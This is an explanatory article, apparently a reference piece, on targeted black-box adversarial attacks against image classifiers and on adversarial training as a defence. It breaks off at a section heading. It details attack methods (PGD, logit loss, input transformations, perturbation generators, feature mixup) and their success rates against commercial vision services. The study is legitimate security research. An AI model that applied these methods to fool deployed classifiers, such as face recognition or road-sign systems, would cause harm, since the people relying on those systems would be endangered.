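# Can adversarial training defend image classifiers against black-box targeted attacks?

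## What are a black-box targeted attack and adversarial training?

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes in a picture's pixel values and outputs one label from a fixed list. In a black-box targeted attack, an attacker who cannot inspect the classifier alters a picture slightly so that the classifier outputs a wrong label of the attacker's choosing. In adversarial training, the defence researchers have studied most, developers attack the training pictures while the classifier is still learning and teach it to label the attacked pictures correctly.

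Both ideas go back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that a barely visible change to a photograph could make a network mislabel it, even if the network had classified the original correctly. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. Their first method was targeted, in that they searched for the smallest change that would make the network output a class they had chosen. In one set of demonstrations, the network labelled every altered photograph as an ostrich.

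### How a classifier arrives at a label

For an image x, the network computes a score, or logit, z_k for each class k. The label f(x) is the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. For example, if a classifier with three classes gives a photograph of a cat scores of 5 for cat, 4.5 for fox and 1 for truck, the probabilities are about 62%, 37% and 1%.

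Training needs a single number for how bad an output is. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class y. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, write it directly in terms of the scores:

L(y) = log(1 + Σ exp(z_k − z_y))

The sum runs over every class k other than y, so the loss is close to zero only when the score of y is much higher than the score of every other class. For the cat photograph, the loss is 0.49 for the correct class, cat, and 4.49 for a wrong class, truck. In ordinary training, the developer calculates how the loss changes with each of the network's weights and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and calculates how the loss changes with each pixel.

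### The attacker's budget, goal and knowledge

An attack changes the image by δ, and the size of δ must stay within a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the experiment allows. Most experiments measure δ in the L-infinity norm, ‖δ‖∞, which is the largest change to any one pixel value. The attacker may then alter every pixel, provided no value changes by more than ε. Other norms favour other kinds of change. The L1 norm, for example, adds up the changes to all the pixels and favours large changes to a few of them.

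Ordinary image files store each colour value of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers rescale these values to run from 0 to 1, so one level is 1/255. A budget of 4/255 lets each value move by up to four levels, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 116 to 124. At 16/255 the range is 104 to 136, a shift of up to about 6% of the full scale in either direction. *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses 16/255 and describes it as common practice. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest that Google Brain ran in 2017, in which the organisers drew budgets at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. Zhao and colleagues found that attacks with the same L-infinity limit differed greatly in how visible they were, so the budget is only a rough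 guide to what a person would notice.

Within the budget, an attacker can have either of two goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class:

f(x + δ) ≠ y

A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs the target class t, the particular wrong class that the attacker wants:

f(x + δ) = t

*Towards Robust Deep Learning with Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers* (2020) treats targeted and untargeted attacks as one problem with different sets of acceptable labels. A targeted attacker accepts a single incorrect label, while an untargeted attacker accepts any incorrect label. On ImageNet, a standard large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the targeted attacker has one acceptable label and the untargeted attacker has 999. Every successful targeted attack is therefore also a successful untargeted attack, but most wrong labels are useless to a targeted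 attacker. Zhao and colleagues explain geometrically that many directions of change, including some random ones, will push an image out of its correct class, but reaching a given class takes a specific direction.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the weights and gradients of the attacked model, the model they want to fool. In a black-box attack, they have neither, but they can work around this in two ways. One is a transfer attack, in which they use a source model, a classifier of their own, to make the altered images, then show those images to the attacked model, hoping to fool it too. (Many papers call the source model the surrogate and the attacked model the target model, which is easy to confuse with the target class.) Szegedy and colleagues found that many of their adversarial examples also fooled networks with a different number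 of layers, and even networks trained on entirely different images.

In a query attack, the attacker sends images to the attacked model and uses its answers to improve the next attempt. The difficulty depends on how much information the answers contain. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) covers two cases where they contain little: the attacker sees either the top label and its probability or only the top label. An attacker can also use queries to prepare a transfer attack, by training a source model to imitate the answers. Zhao and colleagues regard pure transfer as the more realistic threat, because a query attack sends many nearly identical images in a row, which an operator monitoring the traffic can spot. That argument is reasonable for a closely monitored commercial service, but weaker for a classifier that the attacker can buy and query privately.

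### How an attacker computes the change

The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker starts from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it, and repeats one update a few dozen times. For a targeted attack the update is:

x′ ← Clip( x′ − α · sign( ∇L(θ, x′, t) ) )

Here x′ is the altered image so far, and θ is the weights of the model the attacker is working on. L(θ, x′, t) is the cross-entropy loss for the target class t, which is 4.49 for truck in the toy example. The gradient ∇L has one number per pixel value, giving the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that value rose slightly. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by the same amount and the attacker uses the whole L-infinity budget. The step size α, for instance 1/255, sets that amount. The minus sign moves the image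 towards lower loss for t, and so towards a higher probability of the target class. Clip then returns any value more than ε from the original to the edge of the budget, and keeps all values between 0 and 1. With a budget of 4/255 and steps of 1/255, a pixel value of 120/255 that rises at every step reaches 124/255 after four steps and stays there.

For an untargeted attack, the attacker replaces t with the correct class y and the minus with a plus to raise the loss for the correct class. If that class is cat, only one other class, such as fox, has to score higher. A targeted attack that lowers the loss for truck has to raise truck's score above those of both cat and fox, because the sum in the loss includes both.

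A single step with α equal to ε gives the fast gradient sign method, which is older and needs less computation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Kurakin and colleagues call the many-step targeted version the Iterative Target Class Method, and point out that "projected gradient descent" properly names a much broader family of optimisation methods. The literature on attacks still uses the term in the narrower sense.

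PGD needs gradients, which a black-box attacker cannot get from the attacked model. In a transfer attack, the θ in the update therefore belongs to the source model, and the resulting image is not guaranteed to fool the attacked model. Attackers have developed many ways to make transfer more likely. In a query attack, they either estimate a useful direction from the attacked model's outputs or use a search that needs no gradient.

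### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the defence its usual mathematical form. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

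E is the average over images x with correct labels y. The inner maximum is an untargeted attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is training. One training step goes as follows.

1. The developer takes a small batch of images with their correct labels and adds a random change within the budget to each.
2. Holding the weights fixed, the developer runs several steps of untargeted PGD on each image, so that the loss for its correct label rises.
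3. The altered images replace the originals in the batch and keep the original labels. An attacked cat is still a cat.
4. The developer computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, at the altered images, and moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers it.

The developer then throws the altered images away, since they were made to fool a network that has just changed, and starts again with the next batch. In some variants, the developer mixes altered and untouched images in the same batch or uses images altered to fool other models.

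The developer does not need to guess which class a future attacker will want. If the largest loss within the budget is below log 2, about 0.69, then the sum in the cross-entropy formula is below 1. Every wrong class then scores lower than the correct one, so no attack within the budget can cause a misclassification. Solving the inner problem exactly and keeping the loss below log 2 would therefore protect against targeted and untargeted attacks, white-box or black-box, up to that budget.

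PGD, however, is not guaranteed to find the highest loss, because the loss of a neural network has many local peaks and the search may stop at a low one. Mądry and colleagues checked how much this matters on two standard datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). For each of five example images, they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients will not do much better than PGD. They conceded that isolated higher peaks could exist, since their evidence concerns only how hard such peaks are to find.

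### Measures of success

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget; in a strict evaluation, an image counts only if the classifier labels it correctly under every attack. Attack papers usually report success rates instead. The untargeted success rate is the share of altered images that the classifier mislabels, and the targeted success rate is the share that it labels as the target class.

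These numbers can give very different impressions of the same experiment. Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 images that a classifier had labelled correctly, and afterwards 600 have a wrong label but only 50 have the label the attacker wanted. The targeted success rate is 5%, which makes the classifier look robust, but its accuracy under that attack is only 40%. The figures also depend on which images and attacks are counted. Zhao and colleagues count only images that all their undefended models classify correctly, whereas robust accuracy normally counts every test image, so ordinary mistakes lower it too. The organisers of the Google Brain contest ranked defences by their average over all attacks and separately computed each defence's accuracy against its worst attack, which is much closer to what a determined attacker could achieve.

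Robust accuracy limits how often a targeted attack can succeed. If a classifier labels 60% of images correctly under every perturbation within 8/255, no targeted attack with that budget can succeed on more than 40% of them. However, measured robust accuracy can overstate the true figure, because it depends on which attacks the evaluators tried.

### Why one wrong class can cost more than another

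A linear classifier, whose scores are weighted sums of the pixel values, makes the gap between the two goals easy to calculate. Let w_y and w_t be the weights for the correct class and the target class. A change δ moves the score of t relative to that of y by the sum, over all pixel values, of the weight difference times the change. With no value allowed to move by more than ε, the attacker does best to move each one by exactly ε in the direction of the sign of its weight difference. The total shift is then ε times ‖w_t − w_y‖₁, the sum of the absolute weight differences. To bring t level with y, this shift has to close the gap in scores, so the attacker needs

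ε ≥ (z_y − z_t) / ‖w_t − w_y‖₁

Hein and Andriushchenko prove the general version of this bound and show that it is exact for linear classifiers. Pairing the L-infinity norm for the change with the L1 norm for the weights is standard in mathematics and is called duality. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, uses the same pairing to measure the distance from an image to a linear boundary.

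Suppose the norm in the toy example is 100 for every pair of classes. Fox trails cat by 0.5, so raising fox's score to cat's takes a change of at least 0.005, or about 1.3/255. Truck trails cat by 4, so the same calculation gives 0.04, or about 10/255. At a budget of 4/255 or 8/255, an untargeted attack on this photograph succeeds, but a targeted attack towards truck is impossible. At 12/255 the targeted attack may succeed, but the formula gives only a minimum, because truck's score must also exceed fox's, and the change that best raises truck relative to cat is not necessarily the one that best raises it relative to fox.

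Reaching the runner-up class can take a larger change to the image than reaching another class. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the label, therefore chooses the class with the smallest ratio of score gap to the norm of the weight difference. If the difference between the weights for fox and cat had a norm of only 10, reaching fox would take a change of almost 13/255, and truck would be closer than fox.

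A norm of 100 means an average weight difference of less than 0.001 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples exist mainly because many tiny changes add up when they are all in the right direction. Random noise of the same size does very little because its effects mostly cancel out. With equal weight differences and a budget ε of 16/255, the attacker's change shifts the scores by 6.3, while random changes of plus or minus ε typically shift them by about 0.02. Adversarial training therefore uses attacked images rather than noisy ones, which would rarely contain the changes that the network is vulnerable to. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried the sign attack on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, where any error is also the targeted error because there are only two classes. At a very large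 budget of 0.25, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, although people can still read the attacked digits.

In a deep network, which is nonlinear, the weight differences are replaced by gradient differences that vary from point to point. Hein and Andriushchenko show that dividing by the largest gradient difference near the image still gives a guaranteed minimum for the size of the perturbation. The perturbation a targeted attack needs therefore still depends on the target class, so the task differs between papers that choose target classes at random and papers that choose the nearest wrong class.

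Some attackers gain nothing from the extra effort of a targeted attack. Kurakin and colleagues give the example of a spammer who alters an image file to get it past a filter, where any label other than "spam" will do. An impostor who wants to get into one person's account, however, needs the face-recognition system to mistake him for that person. Similarly, a car could drive straight through a junction if its classifier labels a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, but would probably still stop if the label were "no entry".

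## How do attackers make a targeted attack carry over to a model they cannot see?

Untargeted attacks often transfer between models, but targeted attacks almost never did until researchers changed how they made the images. The success rates of targeted attacks on undefended models have since risen from a few per cent to more than 80% for some pairs of models.

### Why some wrong label is easier to transfer than a chosen one

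Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks*, made the first extensive comparison of targeted and untargeted attacks on ImageNet. They used VGG-16, GoogLeNet and three ResNets (ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152) that differ mainly in their number of layers. They chose 100 images that all five networks classified correctly and gave each a target class far in meaning from the correct one. The perturbations had a root mean square of about 23 levels out of 255, so they altered the images more heavily than most later experiments, which cap every change at 16 levels.

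Untargeted adversarial images made on one network reduced the accuracy of the other networks to between 5% and 39%. The source model classified its targeted images as the target class every time, but the other networks did so at most 4% of the time. Larger perturbations did not improve targeted transfer.

To find out why, Liu and colleagues compared the networks' gradients and the regions in which each network outputs a given label. For the same image, the gradients of different networks were almost at right angles, so the best direction for attacking one network was far from the best direction for attacking another. The boundaries around the correct class, however, nearly coincided. The evidence is a flat slice through the space of images, drawn through one photograph of an anemone fish along VGG-16's gradient and a random direction. In all five networks, the correctly labelled region was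 small and had a similar outline. Changing the image along VGG-16's gradient took it out of that region sooner than changing it in the random direction. Far beyond the boundary, the networks disagreed about the label, and each output at most 21 of the 1,000 classes across the whole slice.

An untargeted attacker only has to cross the boundary that the models share, whereas a targeted attacker has to reach the region of one particular class, and most classes have no region on such a slice. One photograph is weak evidence for a general claim about geometry, but it fits the success rates well.

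In the toy classifier from the previous section, gradients almost at right angles can be good enough for an untargeted attack but not for a targeted one. At a budget of 16/255, an attacker who knows the weights can shift the score of one class relative to another by 6.3. If the attacked model's weight differences have the same sizes as the source model's, but their signs agree for only 55% of the pixel values, the angle between the two models' gradients is 84 degrees. The helpful changes then outnumber the harmful ones by 10% of the total, so the shift on the attacked model is about 0.6. Fox trailed cat by 0.5, so the label still changes to fox. Truck trailed cat by 4, so changing the label to truck would take agreement on about 82% of the pixel values. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024), a paper on targeted transfer, describes an untargeted attack as a targeted attack on the easiest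 label, which here is fox.

### Using several source models at once

Liu and colleagues reasoned that an image which fools several models is more likely to fool one more. They therefore attacked the average of k source models, by minimising

−log( α₁p₁(t) + … + α_k p_k(t) )

Here p_i(t) is the probability source model i assigns to the target class, and the weights α sum to 1. They held out each of the five networks in turn, used the other four with equal weights to make adversarial images, and tested those images on the held-out network.

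The targeted success rate rose to 46% on ResNet-50, 43% on ResNet-101, 38% on ResNet-152, 24% on VGG-16 and 11% on GoogLeNet. The perturbations also grew, to about 30 levels, but larger perturbations had not helped with a single source model, so most of the gain probably came from the extra models. The ResNet figures are inflated because the sources always included two models closely related to the one attacked. An attacker who knows nothing about the attacked model's design should expect results closer to those for VGG-16 and GoogLeNet.

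Liu and colleagues also sent images to Clarifai.com, a commercial labelling service whose model, training data and label list they did not know. They judged that 18% of the targeted images made on four networks received labels close to the target class, compared with 2% of those made on VGG-16 alone. For a picture of rose hips with the target class "stupa", a Buddhist monument, the service returned labels including "Buddha" and "temple".

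### Stopping the image from overfitting to its source

A targeted image that always works on its source model but almost never works on others has overfitted, because the change exploits details peculiar to the source model. Developers reduce overfitting in ordinary training by randomly varying the training images, and attackers have adopted the same method. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) tested three such additions to the basic step-by-step attack.

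One method, usually called diverse inputs, is to resize the image by a random amount and pad it before computing each gradient. The adversarial perturbation then has to work at many sizes and positions, so a pattern that depends on exact alignment with the source model's filters is of little use.

Gradient smoothing has a similar purpose. The attacker blurs the gradient with a small grid of weights, typically 5 by 5, so that each pixel's entry becomes a weighted average of its neighbours' entries. This approximates the average gradient over many slightly shifted copies of the image, without computing a gradient for each copy.

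With momentum, the attacker keeps a running total g of past gradients and follows that total at each step:

g ← μ · g + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

x′ ← x′ − α · sign(g)

The factor μ determines how quickly old gradients lose weight in the running total, and at μ = 1 they keep their full weight. The attacker divides each gradient by its L1 norm before adding it, so every gradient has the same total size. The running total smooths out erratic changes of direction between steps.

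Zhao, Liu and Larson found that random input changes alone raised targeted success substantially, while smoothing or momentum alone made little difference, and that combining all three worked best. They suggest that random input changes help most because the attacker draws new ones at every step, whereas the smoothing grid stays fixed. Momentum steadies the search but doesn't give the attacker better information about where the target class lies.

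Zhao, Liu and Larson also ran most of their attacks for 300 steps, which took about three seconds per image on one graphics processor. Earlier researchers had usually stopped after 20 steps or fewer, a habit carried over from untargeted attacks, which converge quickly. Targeted attacks were still improving well after that point. A real attacker has no reason to stop at 20 steps, so the earlier researchers had underestimated the threat.

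### Why cross-entropy stalls and the logit loss does not

More steps help only if each step still improves the image, and under the cross-entropy loss the improvement soon slows down. For the target class t, the loss is

L = −log p_t = −z_t + log Σ exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over all classes, including t. Differentiating with respect to the target class's score gives

∂L/∂z_t = −1 + exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_j) = −(1 − p_t)

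At the start of the attack on the cat photograph, truck has a probability of about 1%, so this gradient is about −0.99. As the attack succeeds on the source model, p_t approaches 1 and the gradient approaches zero. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) works through a two-class case. When the target class leads by 6 points, its probability is 99.75% and the gradient is only −0.0025. The attacker has fooled the source model and receives almost no further signal, although a larger lead might help the image fool a different model.

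Zhao, Liu and Larson replaced cross-entropy with the logit loss, which is simply the negative of the target class's score:

L = −z_t, so ∂L/∂z_t = −1

This gradient never shrinks, however confident the source model becomes, so the attacker can keep raising the score until the budget prevents it.

This explanation is incomplete, because the update uses only the sign of the gradient and momentum divides every gradient by its own size, so a small gradient should move the image as far as a large one. Rounding accounts for part of the problem. When the target class leads by 20 points, the other class has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds p_t to exactly 1. The target class's term then disappears from the gradient.

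The direction of the gradient probably matters as well. *S⁴ST* (2024), which proposes another attack based on random image changes, gives the full gradient with respect to the features φ, the values that feed into the network's last layer. With w_i for the last layer's weights for class i, it is

∂L/∂φ = −(1 − p_t) · w_t + Σ p_i · w_i

where the sum runs over every class except t. The probabilities in that sum add up to 1 − p_t, so the whole expression shrinks together. What remains after rescaling is a push towards the target class and away from an average of its rivals, weighted by how probable the source model finds each one. The attacked model may rank the rivals differently, in which case part of the effort is wasted. The logit loss pushes only towards the target class.

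A comparison in a preprint of the same paper supports this reading. The older Carlini–Wagner loss also uses raw scores, but it pushes down the scores of other classes too. Zhao, Liu and Larson report that it did 20% worse on average than the plain logit loss with ResNet-50 as the source model. They suspect that suppressing the other classes is unnecessary and keeps the target score from rising as high.

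Other researchers kept a more elaborate loss and tried to fix it. *Logit Margin Matters* proposes dividing the scores by a constant before the softmax, so that the probability approaches 1 more slowly. An earlier method, Po+Trip, makes the gradient grow as the attack proceeds and adds a term that pushes the image away from its original class. In tests by Zhao, Liu and Larson, Po+Trip beat cross-entropy for some pairs of models but did worse with a varied set of source models, possibly because the growing gradient made the attack overshoot.

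### How well the logit loss transfers

Zhao, Liu and Larson tested attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-like images from the 2017 Google Brain contest, using the organisers' target classes and a perturbation limit of 16/255. All the attacks included random input changes, smoothing and momentum. When attacks made on ResNet-50 were tried on DenseNet-121, a network with a related design, cross-entropy loss reached a targeted success rate of 26.9% after 20 steps, 39.4% after 100 and 42.6% after 300. The logit loss reached 29.3%, 63.3% and 72.5%. The two losses differed by only 2.4 percentage points at 20 steps, where most earlier studies had stopped.

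The choice of models mattered even more than the choice of loss. These are the targeted success rates of the logit loss after 300 steps, at 16/255:

| Source model | ResNet-50 attacked | DenseNet-121 attacked | VGG-16 attacked | Inception-v3 attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | – | 72.5% | 62.7% | 9.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 43.7% | – | 38.7% | 7.6% |
| VGG-16 | 11.2% | 13.2% | – | 0.9% |
| Inception-v3 | 2.9% | 5.3% | 3.7% | – |

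ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 are much better source models than the other two. Both have skip connections, which carry information past some of the layers, and Zhao, Liu and Larson suggest that these connections help images transfer. They also found Inception-v3 hard to attack from every source model. They suggest the reason is its unusually complicated design, which uses filters of several sizes side by side, but they did not test that explanation.

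Using several source models again helped. When the sources included close relatives of the attacked model, cross-entropy and the logit loss both averaged about 88% success after 100 steps, so this test did not show which was better. When the attacked model had a design unlike any of the sources, the logit loss did clearly better.

The choice of target class also made a large difference, as the toy example suggests. Zhao, Liu and Larson ranked the 1,000 classes by the classifier's scores for each original image and tested targets at different ranks. When the target was the second-ranked class, attacks succeeded 89.9% of the time with cross-entropy and 83.8% with the logit loss. When it was the last-ranked class, the rates fell to 25.1% and 52.8%. It is therefore far easier to get a dog labelled as a similar breed than as a fire engine, and cross-entropy would have looked like the better loss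 in an evaluation that used only easy target classes.

The same team tried the attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service, with 100 images made on all four of their network designs. They sent no queries to the service while making the images. The logit loss achieved 18% targeted success and 51% untargeted success. Cross-entropy matched the untargeted rate but achieved only 7% targeted success. The service returns up to ten labels per image, and Zhao, Liu and Larson counted a targeted attack as successful if the target class, or a class close to it in meaning, appeared anywhere in the list. This is a more generous measure than requiring a match on a single output label.

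### Putting the target class into the image

Zhao, Liu and Larson also made images from random noise, with no limit on how much the pixels could change, and recognisable traces of the target class appeared in them. They concluded that targeted transfer relies on features that different models, and people, associate with the class, whereas an untargeted attack can succeed with patterns that mean nothing to a person. They also computed a single perturbation for each class from a plain grey image and added it to all 1,000 photographs. On average, this produced the target class 65.9% of the time on VGG-16, the model used to compute the perturbations, and 22.8% of the time on ResNet-50, so a perturbation that ignores the photograph often fails to transfer.

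If the perturbation has to carry the target class, an attacker can learn what that class looks like from many examples. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, train a generator, a second neural network that takes in an image and outputs an altered version. Each generator serves one target class. One training step works like this:

1. The attacker draws a batch of ordinary images and a batch of images of the target class.
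2. The generator alters the ordinary images, and the attacker blurs the result slightly and clips it to the budget.
3. The attacker passes both batches through the source model, whose weights stay fixed, and measures how much its outputs for the altered images differ from its outputs for the real examples of the target class.
4. The attacker adjusts the generator's weights to reduce the difference.

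To measure the difference, Naseer and colleagues turn the outputs into probability distributions, P′ for the altered images and Q for the target class, and use the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two distributions p and q this is the sum of p · log(p/q), which is zero only if they are identical. Because it changes when p and q swap places, Naseer and colleagues add both versions:

D(P′ ‖ Q) + D(Q ‖ P′)

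Attackers include rotated, cropped and recoloured copies of the ordinary images in the training data, so the generator learns patterns that survive such changes. A final term in the loss compares the similarities among the altered images with those among real examples of the target class. Since the loss compares whole distributions, the attacker does not need the source model's class boundaries, which differ from model to model. The method even works with a source model trained on unlabelled images.

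With a perturbation budget of 16/255, generators trained on ResNet-50 succeeded 81.6% of the time on DenseNet-121 and 78.2% on VGG-19, averaged over ten target classes with 49,950 images each. The best earlier generator reached 73.6% and 64.6%. The improvement was much greater for generators trained on VGG-19, a poor source model, whose success rate on DenseNet-121 rose from 16.3% to 45.8%. Replacing ordinary training photographs with paintings barely affected the results, which suggests that the generator learns mostly about the target class rather than the images it alters.

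Naseer and colleagues also reported very low success for attacks that optimise each image separately, such as 3.4% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 with momentum. Zhao, Liu and Larson closed much of the gap with the generator by running such attacks for longer, using the logit loss and random input changes. In their comparison on ten target classes, the generator had 79.6% success from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, and the logit attack had 75.9%. With four ResNets as source models, the logit attack did better, with 99.4% success against the generator's 92.9%. At a budget of 8/255 with the same sources, the logit attack had 92.6% success and the generator 63.2%. Zhao, Liu and Larson attribute this larger difference to the generator's reliance on visible patterns of the target class, which a small budget suppresses.

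The two approaches also differ in how much computation and data they need. Naseer and colleagues trained each generator for 20 passes over 50,000 images and needed 1,300 examples of the target class. Targeting every ImageNet class would take 1,000 generators. But once a generator is trained, altering another image takes only one pass through it, which suits an attacker who wants the same wrong label on many images.

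Byun, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples*, return to optimising each image separately but interfere with the source model while the attack is running. Their method, clean feature mixup, first passes a batch of unaltered images through the source model and stores the features from its deeper layers. At each step of the attack, it mixes some of them into the features of the altered image:

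f′ = (1 − a) · f + a · f_clean

The mixing ratio a is a random number between 0 and 0.75 that differs for each channel of the layer. Each layer has only a 10% chance of being active at any step, because constant interference would stop the attack from making progress. The stored features may come from the same photograph, which pulls the output back towards the correct class, or from another one in the batch, which usually pulls it towards some other class. A change that relies on a few of the source model's features will often fail under this interference, so the attack has to find a wider range of features that point to the target class.

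Byun and colleagues used the logit loss, 300 steps and a budget of 16/255. From ResNet-50 to Inception-v3, the basic attack with random input changes succeeded 9.2% of the time, close to the 9.4% that Zhao, Liu and Larson had found for the same pair. Returning the image to its original size after each random change raised the success rate to 30.7%, and adding feature mixing raised it to 65.5%. Inception-v3 had therefore seemed resistant largely because the earlier attacks were weak. Feature mixing increased the time per image only from 3.3 to 3.7 seconds.

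Feature mixing did less well on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. ResNet-50 and the other networks so far are convolutional, meaning that they slide small filters across the image. Feature-mixing attacks crafted on ResNet-50 succeeded 46.1% of the time on LeViT, a transformer that borrows from convolutional designs, but only 4.3% of the time on ViT, the original vision transformer. An attack that renders the image onto random three-dimensional objects did slightly better on ViT, at 5.1%, but took more than twice the computing time.

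### Results on undefended models in 2026

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reran many of these attacks under the same settings in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. They used ResNet-50 as the default source model, 1,000 images, 300 steps and a budget of 16/255. The table gives the targeted success rates of six methods on two convolutional networks and two transformers.

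| Method | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit loss | 22.8% | 19.4% | 2.4% | 10.5% |
| Naseer and colleagues' generator | 71.8% | 32.8% | 8.0% | 30.5% |
| Clean feature mixup | 54.2% | 46.9% | 21.6% | 46.0% |
| Everywhere | 64.2% | 44.5% | 23.0% | 54.7% |
| M3D | 89.2% | 59.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| L2T | 80.5% | 79.4% | 41.5% | 84.3% |

Everywhere attacks many small regions of the image so that it covers whichever parts a model relies on. M3D trains a generator against two models and reduces the disagreement between them, so the generator depends less on the quirks of either. L2T, which was designed for untargeted attacks, transforms the image before each gradient calculation. Wang and colleagues call Everywhere the best of the attacks that transform the input, but in their own results L2T beats it on all seven undefended models other than the source model.

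These attacks succeed far more often than the single-source attacks of 2016, which almost never produced the target class on another network, and they now work on transformers too. L2T succeeds on about two in five images against ViT, the hardest of the undefended models to attack. The choice of source models still matters. The benchmark's basic ensemble attack, which averages several convolutional networks, had a success rate of 40.4% on VGG-16 but less than 1% on each of the four transformers.

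The absolute figures are not comparable across studies. From ResNet-50 to VGG-16, the logit loss reached 62.7% in the tests by Zhao, Liu and Larson but only 22.8% in those by Wang and colleagues. This is probably partly because Wang and colleagues tested each idea mostly on its own, with momentum as the common base, whereas Zhao, Liu and Larson also used random input changes and smoothing. Different versions of ResNet-50 may explain some of the rest, since Wang and colleagues recommend newer weights that resist attacks better. An attacker can combine methods, so testing them separately can understate what is possible.

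Other choices can make an attack look stronger than it is. Wang and colleagues point out that several studies tested altered images as unrounded numbers without saving them as image files. A real attacker usually has to submit a file, and saving one rounds every pixel value to a whole number and, with JPEG, also compresses the image. Wang and colleagues also ask researchers to report how much computation an attack uses, because many of the stronger attacks calculate several gradients per step. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* recommends fine-tuning an image that an ordinary attack has already produced. This short further search takes less computation than running a more elaborate attack from the beginning.

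All these gains are on undefended models, and none of the six methods in the table exceeded 0.2% on the benchmark's adversarially trained model.

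## What did the first adversarially trained defences show?

Researchers built the first adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers between 2016 and 2018. Several looked robust mainly because the early tests used weak attacks. Most of those tests also counted an attack as successful if it caused any wrong label, so they give only indirect evidence about targeted attacks.

### Single-step training and gradient masking

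Running many steps of PGD on every training image takes a lot of computation. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio therefore trained an Inception-v3 network on ImageNet with a single-step attack, a variant of the fast gradient sign method that steps towards the class the network considers least likely. The trained network resisted single-step attacks, but white-box attacks with many steps still fooled it. Many-step attacks rarely transferred between models at the time, so the researchers concluded that the network should also be safe from black-box attackers.

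Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed that this conclusion was wrong. They attacked 10,000 ImageNet images, changing each pixel value by at most 16 levels out of 256, and counted any wrong label as an error. Images made with the adversarially trained network's own gradients raised its error rate only from 22.0% to 26.6%, but images made on Inception-v4, an undefended network, raised it to 36.3%. The black-box attack was therefore stronger than the white-box attack. On an ordinary Inception-v3, the white-box attack was much stronger, with an error rate of 69.6% compared with 43.8% for the best transfer attack.

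The cause is gradient masking. The changes that would fool the network still exist, but its gradient at the original image no longer points towards them. Suppose that raising one pixel value lowers the loss slightly over the first level and then raises it steeply over the next 15. An attacker following the gradient at the original value would lower the pixel, and a single step of 16 levels in that direction would miss the rise. If a random step first moves the pixel up a few levels, the gradient there gives the attacker the right direction.

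Training can produce such a loss surface because the network's weights affect both halves of the min-max problem. Training minimises the loss on the attacked images, which is low if the network classifies every nearby image correctly, but also if the single-step attack finds only harmless changes.

To measure the effect, Tramèr and colleagues compared the loss from the single step with the highest loss that a multi-step attack could find. The single step reached 19% of that loss on an ordinary Inception-v3 and only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The trained network's gradients were larger on average (0.17, against 0.10 on the ordinary one), so the problem was their direction, not their size. Tramèr and colleagues then used half the budget for a random change before taking the gradient step. This raised the trained network's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%, higher than the 58.3% produced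 by two ordinary gradient steps.

Gradient masking gives little protection against a transfer attack, because the attacker takes the gradients from another model. But it makes white-box tests misleading, and Tramèr and colleagues advise researchers to test every defence with both white-box and transfer attacks. Mądry and colleagues saw a similar failure when networks they trained with the fast gradient sign method at a large budget had no robustness to PGD.

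Later work partly rescued single-step training. In an April 2020 note, Tramèr and colleagues cite Wong and colleagues, who used single-step training with a random start and obtained white-box robustness comparable to that of multi-step training. This requires tuning the step sizes and stopping training early enough. Tramèr and colleagues had tried a random start on MNIST without that tuning. Their network classified more than 90% of images correctly under the attack used in training, but only 18% under 20-step PGD.

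### Training on other models' attacks

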